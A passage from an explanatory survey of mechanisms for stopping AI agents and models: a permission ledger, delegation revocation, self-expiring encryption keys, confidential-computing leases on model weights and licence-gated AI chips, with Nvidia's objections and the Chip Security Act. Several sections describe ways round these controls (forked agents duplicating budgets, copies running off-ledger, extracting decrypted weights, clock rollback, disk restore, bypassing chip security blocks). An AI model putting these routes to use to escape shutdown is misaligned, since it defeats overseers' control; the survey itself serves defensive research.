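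These results show that the program follows its own rules in the cases its designers thought of. The 64 decisions are the same 32 made twice by the same ledger, so a mistake in the ledger's rules could appear in both sets. The 32 contention tests cover every combination of five two-way choices about the order of commands (2⁵ = 32), but the commands ran one after another, so the tests can't show how a ledger spread over several machines would handle simultaneous requests. The prototype also doesn't verify who is sending a request, which a real ledger would have to do.

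Zhu and Wang also classified the cases under simpler rules. One of these, which checks each generation separately against its parent's limit, gave the correct answer in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three it missed was the fork that duplicates a budget. The ledger's advantage in this score therefore depends on how many such cases the designers included, and the score does not measure how often deployed agents duplicate their permissions.

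The crash tests also point to a possible availability problem. While a replacement is pending, the ledger reserves the old version's remaining budget and blocks its new actions. This reservation remained in place in the 12 tests where the old version survived. The prototype has no timer to release it, so the old version seems to be stuck until someone completes or cancels the replacement. Making the reservation expire automatically would solve this.

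### Restored servers that get a new identity

Microsoft already treats some restored servers as new. Its domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a company's network, each hold a reserved pool of numbers for new accounts. A controller restored from an old snapshot could issue numbers it had already used. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that the controller compares an identifier supplied from outside the virtual machine with a stored copy. If the two differ, the controller takes a new identity for exchanging data with other controllers and discards its pool of numbers.

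This depends on the outside identifier changing whenever someone restores the machine. Dell's *NVP-vProxy* describes a backup product that restored domain controllers without changing the identifier, so the server could fail to detect the rollback. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* says a duplicate controller may start normally if the software hosting the virtual machine supplies no identifier. Zhu and Wang's ledger relies less on the backup tool. If a tool restored an agent without registering it as a new generation, the agent would present its identity from the time of the backup. The ledger would refuse the agent if another version had since replaced it. Otherwise the agent would spend from the current version's balance, and revoking that version would stop the agent too.

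### Ending all work under one permission

Even if the ledger refuses an agent's next request, work that it has already passed on may continue. It could have put a message in a queue or reserved something with a supplier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also by Zhu and Wang, proposes a way to establish that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, the root being the original grant. The procedure has four steps:

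1. A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can extend it or delegate it further.
2. Every service blocks new actions under the grant and lists those it accepted before the block.
3. A coordinator matches each message that one service sent with its acceptance, refusal or expiry at another.
4. A verifier decides whether the work has ended, has not ended, or can't be determined.

The third step is necessary because two services can both report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. In the fourth step, a timeout never counts as proof that the work has ended. So if a service offers no way to block or inspect its pending work, the result stays undetermined however long the operator waits.

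The program gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, including two that it correctly left undetermined because evidence was missing. The tests used simulated services on one machine, so they do not show whether real providers could supply the necessary records. A service's block does not cancel actions the service had already accepted, even if they take effect later.

If two owners have authorised the same agent and one withdraws permission, the agent can continue a job only if the other owner's current permission covers the job and the system explicitly moves the job to that permission.

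*VERA* deals with a smaller change, the withdrawal of a single delegation. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a research agent, which delegates to a translator. If the scheduler withdraws its delegation, the research agent and translator should keep their access through the billing agent. VERA defines the agents that lose access as

those reachable from a root before the withdrawal − those reachable after it.

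Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation would mistakenly stop the research agent and translator. A company that cancels only the agents it manages can miss a translator that should be stopped but is run by another company.

VERA's designers tested these rules on agents built with LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another parent, VERA preserved the agent, while cancelling everything below the delegation stopped it. They repeated each combination of workflow and input 20 times, so the test covered far fewer than 320 distinct situations. The result also follows from the definition, but the test shows that software can collect the necessary records from running agents.

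When several delegations end together, the correct method is to remove all of them first and then check which agents are still reachable. If the scheduler and billing agent both withdraw, each withdrawal considered alone leaves the research agent with another parent, so a program that calculated them separately and combined the results would cancel no agents. In nearly 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, calculating them separately missed at least one agent that should have been cancelled about 21% of the time.

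VERA does not deliver the cancellations, so a service may act on an old one-hour permission until it expires. VERA's designers suggest budgeting for

v × (T + δ)

actions. This is Parakhin's formula for unauthorised actions, v × T, with the delay in delivering the cancellation, δ, added to the permission's lifetime. Zhu and Wang's ledger avoids this delay, but an unreachable ledger stops every agent that depends on it.

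### Actions that bypass the ledger

All these designs require every consequential action to pass a checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid. This is the first of the ten assumptions behind Zhu and Wang's proofs. If an agent knows a company credit card number and a shop accepts the card without consulting the ledger, a hundred copies of the agent can together spend up to the card's limit, whatever the ledger has allotted to them.

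Like any outside check, the ledger can't count or stop what a copy does on someone else's computer, where the copy can keep running, make further copies and use credentials from elsewhere.

The ledger also needs its own protection against rollback, such as a hardware counter that restoring a backup cannot reset. If its operator restores the ledger from yesterday's backup, today's spending and revocations disappear, and agents can spend the same money again and use revoked permissions. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report of a similar fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database.

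## Files and model weights whose key disappears

Encryption can sometimes make a copy of a model on someone else's computer unusable, whereas a ledger or a gate can only refuse an agent's requests. If every copy of a file needs the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once, including old backups and forgotten copies. It is difficult to make every copy of the key disappear on time.

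### Vanish

Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009), in *Vanish*, tried to do this for emails and other private files. In their example, Ann writes to her friend Carla about a possible divorce, and her husband's lawyer later subpoenas the copy in an email provider's archive. Ann can't delete that copy, and a court might order her to hand over her passwords. Vanish therefore uses a key that Ann never sees:

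1. The program encrypts Ann's message with a random key.
2. It splits the key into pieces and deletes its own copy of the key.
3. It stores the pieces at random positions in a distributed hash table, a database spread over the computers of a peer-to-peer network.
4. It attaches to the encrypted message a number from which Carla's program can work out those positions.

Carla's program collects the pieces, rebuilds the key and displays the message. The prototype stored its pieces in Vuze, a file-sharing network of more than a million computers that drop each entry after eight hours, so nobody has to delete the pieces. Kohno compared the process to writing a message on a beach at low tide, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Researchers try a new approach to computer security*.

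For messages that should last longer, a home computer can rebuild the key before the eight hours end, split it into new pieces and store them at new positions. This works as a lease, so the message lapses if the computer stays off too long. Vanish fails closed because Geambasu and colleagues designed it for data that users would rather lose early than see disclosed.

### Threshold secret sharing

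Vanish splits the key into n pieces with a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Any k of the pieces can rebuild the key, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. When k is 2, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is a point on that line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with any height. When k is 7, the line is replaced by a polynomial curve of degree six, which takes seven points to determine. Real programs do the arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, so that six points leave every possible key equally likely.

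If each piece is still available with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that someone can rebuild the key is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pieces from n. Vanish's browser extension made 10 pieces by default and needed 7. When each piece has an even chance of surviving, the result is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 17%. When each has a one-in-four chance, it is about 0.35%, whereas a key stored in one piece would still be there 25% of the time. Splitting thus makes the key disappear more sharply than the pieces do.

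Geambasu and colleagues tested this on the live network in January 2009. About 1% of keys stored in one piece disappeared before the eight hours were up, and about 5% survived long afterwards. With 50 pieces, of which 45 were needed, each kind of failure happened less than 0.1% of the time. When 99 of 100 pieces were needed, files became unreadable after about four hours, because the key could not be recovered once two pieces were lost.

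### How the keys were recovered

Vanish works only if nobody collects the pieces while they still exist. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) joined Vuze under many identities and saved the pieces that other computers passed to them. The pieces were easy to collect because Vuze copies each entry to about 20 computers so that it survives when some of them leave.

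In one test, Wolchok and colleagues obtained 957 of 1,040 pieces, or 92%, and decrypted all 104 files. They didn't need every piece because, by the formula, an attacker with p = 0.92 can rebuild 99.4% of keys that need 7 pieces out of 10. The threshold makes the chance of recovering a key rise sharply as an attacker collects more pieces, just as it makes that chance fall sharply as pieces are lost.

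The Vanish team had estimated that using this kind of attack to recover a quarter of all files under the 45-of-50 setting would cost at least $860,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues put the cost at about $4,850. Recovering 99% of files under the default setting would have cost about $5,900 a year.

The University of Washington team accepted that Vuze had not been adequately protected, and worked with a Vuze developer to reduce the copying and make it harder for one participant to pose as many. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues report in *New Directions for Self-Destructing Data Systems* that these changes made the attack more than a thousand times harder. They also describe Cascade, which divides a key among several kinds of storage so that an attacker has to break into all of them. The team measured the improvement on the live network, but its earlier cost estimate had been wrong by a factor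 of more than 100, so an outside test would be more convincing.

Wolchok and colleagues argued that storing the pieces of the key on servers run by one organisation would make that organisation a trusted third party, which Vanish was meant to avoid. This is less of a problem for model weights, because a developer that licenses its weights usually wants to control the key itself.

In the example, Ann trusts Carla not to save or print the message. Geambasu and colleagues contrast this with digital rights management, which assumes that users are untrustworthy. A developer whose weights run on a customer's machine can't rely on trust either, so it needs hardware that prevents the customer from saving a copy.

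### Lending a key to approved hardware

Such hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Running software inside one is called confidential computing. A developer could use it to lend out a model for a limited time in five steps:

1. **Encrypted storage.** The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own server. Anyone may hold the encrypted file.
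2. **Remote attestation.** The customer's machine starts an approved program in the protected area, and the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded. The developer's server checks this signature and the software.
3. **Key release.** The server sends the key in a form that only this protected area can decrypt, together with an end time.
4. **Use.** The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.
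5. **Renewal or erasure.** Before the end time, the program requests a renewal and attests again. If no renewal arrives, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

*Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on users' own devices, encrypts the weights and delivers the key after attestation. It then disguises the weights so that an ordinary graphics chip outside the protected area can compute with them without revealing them. The time limit resembles the one in *ACLE-MCP* (2026), where an agent's tool calls need a lease issued after attestation. The lease works only for the program that received it, and the call is blocked if any check fails. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a licence tied to one device, which would stop the weights from running on other machines but would not by itself stop them from running on that device.

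Erasing the key does not stop a model that is already running. A server normally loads the weights once, when the service starts, and keeps them in the accelerator's memory until the service stops, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM*. The model does not use the decryption key again, so it could go on answering questions for months after someone destroyed the key. The approved program must therefore erase the weights too, and attestation lets the developer verify that the program includes this step.

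If the developer keeps a master copy of the key, a machine that lapses by mistake can request it again. Destroying the only copy is much riskier. An earlier anti-smuggling design for chips permanently overwrote a device's key after a failed check. *5G CATS* (2026) replaces this with a renewable lease because honest devices sometimes fail. At the 0.1% failure rate it assumes for them, the earlier design would permanently disable a working device after an average of about six weeks of hourly checks.

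### Google's deployment and the cost in speed

Google already sells a version of Gemini that runs on customers' premises. The models run only on Google-certified hardware, in confidential virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists remote attestation among the measures that protect the weights while they are in use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the chips include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, and that both processors and accelerators use confidential computing.

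Cirrascale, a cloud company, also offers Gemini on machines with no outside network connection. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in an interview reposted on longform.social that the model is held in memory, not on a hard drive. If someone tampers with the machine, it turns itself off and the model is gone. This is close to a disappearing key, but it is triggered by tampering rather than a missed renewal. Because the machine can't fetch renewals over a network, it would need its own clock to enforce an end date, and someone would have to bring each extension by hand.

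Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without the protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one accelerator, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
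| Running the same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Running a model on one accelerator, with software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves run almost as fast as before, but encrypting the data and commands sent between chips takes time. Each command to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer, so software that sends hundreds of separate commands for every piece of text slows down badly, while software that bundles them hardly slows down. Training is slower because the accelerators exchange much more data.

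Other estimates of the overhead differ. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion, whereas Jain and colleagues cite 10–20% and say this is why most models still run without the protection. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low figure, but they compared identical machines and published the bad results along with the good ones. They did not measure how long attestation takes. With a five-minute lease, every machine would repeat it 288 times a day, so that time matters more here than in ordinary confidential computing.

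Recovering from a mistaken lapse also takes time. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to one accelerator at about 10 gigabytes a second, so refilling its 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take at least 18 seconds, plus the time to read the file and restart the software. The program could instead pause and leave the weights in memory until the renewal arrives. That makes recovery almost instant, but the decrypted weights stay on a machine that no longer has permission to use them.

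It is unclear how safe model weights are in the accelerator's memory. According to Asad and Grunseid, weights stay encrypted even there, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this feature to Nvidia's B100 but not to the older H100. Jain and colleagues say instead that both generations control which software may read the memory but store the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow, so someone who probes the hardware could still read them. Neither of the first two sources settles the matter, because Asad and Grunseid did not test security and no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* was written.

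The protected area must also control what leaves it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for restricted input and output channels as well as encrypted memory, so that neither an accident nor an attacker can send the weights out. An agent that copies its own encrypted file to another computer cannot run it there, but if its tools can read the decrypted weights, it can make a copy that has no time limit.

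### Clocks, counters and restored disks

If the customer sets the machine's clock back every morning, the program never reaches the end time, so it never erases anything. Wrong clocks kept some copies of Code Red spreading in a similar way. A virtual machine often gets its time from the software that hosts it, which the customer may control. The device therefore needs either a protected clock or a signed time from the developer at each renewal and a protected timer to measure the time since then.

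A customer may also be able to recover a deleted key by restoring an old copy of the disk. Suppose the program saves the key to disk so that it can restart without contacting the developer, and deletes the key when the lease ends on Thursday. If the customer copied the disk on Monday and restores it on Friday, the deleted key is back. Every signature on the disk is still valid, because the data are genuine but old. Encrypting the saved key doesn't prevent this if the device can still decrypt it.

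A monotonic counter inside the chip can detect this, because the number saved on Monday's disk will be lower than the chip's. But the counter does not measure time, so if the customer switches the machine off on Monday and on again the next month, the two numbers will still match. Only a clock can show that the lease has ended.

The chip could also hold a small key that the program uses to encrypt its saved state and replaces at every renewal. Old disk copies become unreadable once the chip erases the old key. Lethe, a storage system by Chou, Conrad-Shah, Barker and others, applies this principle to whole disks. Destroying a single key makes the deleted data unreadable, but the system needs a small, fixed amount of storage that can be erased securely. Neither method works if the customer can restore the chip's own memory.

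| What the customer does | Effect without a defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the clock back | The lease never ends | Protected clock, or signed time with a protected timer |
| Restores an old disk | An erased key returns | Counter or replaceable key inside the chip |
| Resends an old renewal message | The device accepts an expired permission | A new random number in each request, which the reply must repeat |
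| Pauses the virtual machine | A timer that counts only running time stops | A clock that keeps running during the pause |

Pausing is the least serious of these. If a ten-minute lease counts only running time, a customer can spread the ten minutes over a year by pausing, but can't get more than ten minutes in total.

A device with a reliable connection can request the key at each start instead of saving it. The developer's server then keeps the record, and restoring the customer's disk does not recover the key. The device still needs a timer to end the current lease. If the server is down when a machine restarts, the model stays off.

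### One-time programs and leased software

Making a model expire without special hardware would be better, but ordinary software cannot enforce even a one-use limit, because anyone who copies the model before its first run can restore that copy afterwards.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in *One-Time Programs* (2008) how very simple hardware could change this. Their memory device stores two secrets, releases the one the user chooses and destroys the other. The rest of the program can be ordinary software. The programmer turns the computation into a circuit of logic gates and encrypts every gate, so that the circuit works only with the right secret for each bit of the input. Each memory device holds the two secrets for one bit, one for a 0 and one for a 1.

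A user who wants to run the program on the input 101 takes the "1" secret from the first device, the "0" secret from the second and the "1" secret from the third. With these, the user can compute the answer for 101. To run it on 100 as well, the user would need the "0" secret from the third device, which has already destroyed it. Copying the encrypted circuit doesn't help, because the circuit never contained the missing secret.

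The method works in principle for any computation, but each run needs a new encrypted circuit, so it is impractical for large language models. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token of text. At about 100 gates per multiplication and 32 bytes per gate, the circuit for a single token would take up about 320 terabytes. Confidential computing has far less overhead because it protects a general-purpose processor, but the developer has to trust much more complicated hardware.

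Quantum physics offers another approach, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In *Secure Software Leasing*, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa asked whether a vendor could lend out a program as a quantum state, take it back and be sure that the borrower had kept no working copy. They proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no method works for every program, even excluding programs that a borrower could reconstruct from their outputs alone. They found a method for some programs that give the same answer to almost every input, such as a check that accepts only one secret password. This method rules out only copies that run in the prescribed way.

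Language models fall outside that class of programs because they give useful and varied answers to nearly every input. The impossibility proof means nobody can rely on a general leasing method, but it does not rule out a special one for language models. No form of leasing prevents a borrower from recording a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Software leasing of this kind also ends only when the borrower returns the state. A borrower who never returns it keeps a working program, so a vendor who wanted a fixed end date would need something else to enforce it.

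### Copies that no longer need the key

An attacker can defeat an expiring key, whether it protects private files or model weights, by copying the key or the decrypted data before the key expires. Wolchok and colleagues saved the pieces of Vanish's keys while they were still available. Someone who extracts a model's weights from memory during a lease can likewise keep using them after the lease ends.

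The risk of a leak grows with the number of machines. If a developer lends its weights to 1,000 machines, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One leak is enough to defeat the expiry, because the recipient can make any number of copies. Shorter leases reduce this risk only if they reduce how long decrypted weights stay in memory. A machine that renews its lease every five minutes all year holds them as long as one with a yearly lease.

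*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) makes the same point about hardware protection, which does nothing once a model has left the protected machine. It proposes building a control into the model so that it works properly only for someone who has a secret "key" (a means of unlocking the model's abilities, not a cryptographic key). This could make stolen weights less useful, but a thief who also obtains the secret can keep both, and neither expires.

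A time limit on a key can disable a model only if no unencrypted copy exists outside the protected hardware, which rules out weights that a developer has published openly. For other weights, a missed renewal can stop every copy that still needs the key, including copies the developer has lost track of. However, the developer usually cannot prove that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

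## AI chips that stop without a renewed licence

A stolen, unencrypted copy of a model still needs a processor to run, so a designer can put the limit on the chip instead of the file. Under offline licensing, an AI chip needs a signed licence to work, and it stops once it has done the amount of computation the licence allows. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can load the licences by hand.

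The idea comes from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security and one by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND. Both proposed it to support American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A smuggled chip would stop once its licence ran out, and in an emergency a regulator could halt chips more widely by no longer issuing licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a detailed design for firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

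### Licences checked by firmware

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key.
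2. The chipmaker's servers deliver the licences. For chips without a network connection, the owner can request licences by email.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the allowance. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which falls with every clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it refuses all computation.

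The third step works only if the owner can't erase the record of used licences, so the chip needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up. Petrie suggests using the chip's spare fuses, each of which can change only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. If each licence uses one fuse and a chip has 100, licences must last more than 18 days on average to cover five years. Restarts use up fuses too, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence and needs a new one. The chip could instead put a random number in each licence request for the regulator to sign, so it wouldn't need the record.

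Petrie estimated that a firmware version could reach new and existing chips within a year, provided they had common security features that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. More than two and a half years later, no chipmaker seems to have adopted it. Existing chips are harder to cover because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, but neither incentive would matter much to someone who bought the chips illegally.

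### Licences checked by the circuit

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each performing an essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block would work only while it had an allowance. Without enough working blocks, the chip's calculations would come out wrong.

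To renew, a block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser signs the number, and the block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the owner has no saved allowance to restore.

Petrie calls the blocks deadman's switches. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Renewing them is a larger job, because an authoriser serving a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second to renew every block twice a day.

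| | Firmware version | Circuit version |
|---|---|---|
| What the allowance counts | Clock cycles | Operations that each block performs |
| Defence against reusing a licence | Record of used licence numbers | New random number in each request |
| Restart after a power cut | Possible with a stored, unused licence | Needs a new licence from the authoriser |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |
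| Time to deployment, as Petrie estimated in 2024 | About a year | Two to four years, for new chips |

### Classes of attack

Attacks on the firmware version include running modified or outdated firmware, reusing a licence, sharing one among several chips, tampering with the meter and disabling the halt mechanism. A single flawed firmware release can remain a problem indefinitely on chips whose owners never install the fix. Petrie considers attacks on the circuit version through logical flaws, induced faults, physical changes to the circuit, extraction of secrets, sabotage during manufacture and broken cryptography.

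Petrie's defence relies on making an attacker bypass many blocks on many chips. The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that needs delicate work on every chip may be too slow and unreliable to be useful. If an attacker has probability q of bypassing any one block without damaging the chip, and the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all m blocks is qᵐ. Even if q is 99.9%, the attacker would succeed with a 10,000-block chip only about once in 22,000 attempts.

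Identical blocks don't fail independently, however. If there is a probability s that one flaw defeats all of them at once, the attacker's chance becomes

s + (1 − s)qᵐ.

If s is 1%, adding blocks cannot bring the chance below 1%. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different cryptographic methods, and others would use no cryptography and instead compare part of a long secret that the chip shares with the authoriser.

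Neither design seems to have been built, so there are no results from attempts to break them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says manufacturers would probably have to harden the chips during production, and that it may be hard to design a mechanism that can resist adversaries. Petrie wanted researchers independent of the chipmakers to attack the firmware version, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to its customers than about security.

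### The computation left on a licence

A licensed chip can keep working until its licence expires, even if the authoriser has lost control of it. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations during a 30-day licence (2,592,000 seconds). Someone who diverts 10,000 such chips just after renewal and runs them at full speed can therefore perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences expire. That is roughly what Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

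For N chips that perform r operations a second on licences of length T, with k unused licences stored for each chip,

remaining computation ≤ N × r × T × (1 + k).

The remainder is proportional to the licence period. For the same 10,000 chips with no stored licences, it is:

| Licence period | Operations remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
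| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

In practice, chips don't train models at full speed. If they reach 40% of full speed, a licence that counts clock cycles still ends after 30 days, when the 10,000 chips have performed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. If the licence counts operations instead, the chips can perform the full 2.6 × 10²⁵, which takes 75 days.

Smuggled chips would usually have much less allowance left, because in both designs a chip loses its current allowance when it loses power, and a smuggler has to unplug a server to ship it. The full remaining allowance is a danger mainly when chips stay where they are. For example, an authorised owner might start a forbidden training run, or a government might seize a data centre and keep it running.

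Stored licences are an exception, because in the firmware version they can travel with the chip. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. In the circuit version, nobody can prepare a licence before the block has produced its random number. But each licence adds to the allowance, so the authoriser still has to limit how many it issues to a running chip.

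*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 620 a day. If every chip had arrived with a full 30-day licence, about 18,500 would have been usable at any one time. No chip would have arrived usable if its licence had ended when the smugglers unplugged it.

These licence periods limit a single copied agent differently from a large training run. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one chip's 30-day licence covers about 13 billion tokens at full speed, or 1.3 billion at a tenth of that speed. The copy can also move to an older or foreign chip that needs no licence. On chips that do need one, expiry stops every model, including open-weight models that no key protects, and it stops legitimate work too. Petrie hopes that later versions could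 license only particular models or tasks.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose periodic authorisation of chips to supplement export controls. They expect firmware measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but accept that these measures can't provide perfect security.

Nvidia rejects the whole approach. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a control built into a chip gives hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s U.S. government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak out, because Chinese regulators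 had summoned it a few days earlier over suspected back doors in one of its chips.

The objection to back doors is easier to answer, because a licence gives its issuer no access to the customer's data and the customer can carry every message by hand. But Petrie acknowledges that each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an operator can't tell by inspecting them whether other data is leaving the chip. Outside experts would have to examine the chip's design and manufacture.

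The objection to kill switches is harder to answer, because an issuer that can withhold licences could stop a customer's chips by mistake or under political pressure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a related open research question: how to protect an off switch from human hackers, or from a misaligned AI that shuts down other AI systems.

Anyone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences, but can't stop any chips with the key alone. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, keeping the keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. After a theft, the firmware version can receive a new public key through an update, at least on chips whose owners cooperate. In the circuit version, the public key is permanent, so anyone with the stolen private key can unlock those chips for as long as they last.

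If the key were destroyed, chips that depend on it would stop permanently once their current licences ran out, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

A failed licence server could cause an outage like the one at O2, but in data centres. To allow time for repairs, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. With the circuit version, a long licence doesn't help after a power cut because the allowance returns to zero. A data centre that loses both power and its connection can't resume work until new licences arrive. The firmware version recovers more easily because it can store spare licences, but these also let diverted chips do more computation before they stop.

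*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the option of slowing the chip down instead of stopping it. This would make mistakes less harmful, but at 10% of full speed, the 10,000 diverted chips in the example could perform another 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations every 300 days.

Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

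The satellite example is relevant, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence. It comes from a market where American controls already restrict Nvidia's sales, so it can't show how buyers elsewhere would respond to licensing. Petrie replies that licensing could open markets, since a government that knew the chips would stop without approval might allow sales to customers it would otherwise refuse. That may persuade a buyer who has no other way to get the chips, but one who can already buy them without a licence has little reason to accept the risk of losing them.

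### Location checks in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips but would not require any chip to expire. The bill as introduced in May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and allowed the Secretary to make such measures compulsory.

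A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), removed those ways from the study. It also added that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.)

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the Chip Security Act on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June the bill's sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Secretary would have a year to require a way of verifying whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. This could be an on-site audit, a periodic attestation by a trusted company, or an exchange of signals between the chip and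 a server at a known location. Chips in the United States would be exempt, and the Secretary could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

The kill-switch clause also seems to cover offline licensing, because a chip without a valid licence stops working. The bill would not require such licensing, but the clause does not forbid it, and the amendment leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. The bill allows for improved security mechanisms later, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that under the committee's version these might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes.

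According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include the Act in the defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even the location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do the checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Offline licensing is more demanding because it has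 to stop a chip that its owner may be trying to keep running, not just report a problem.

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, covers only tracking. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. That would be close to Petrie's proposal if the licences had to be renewed, but a chip with a permanent licence could keep running after its owner lost approval.

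### Nvidia Sentry

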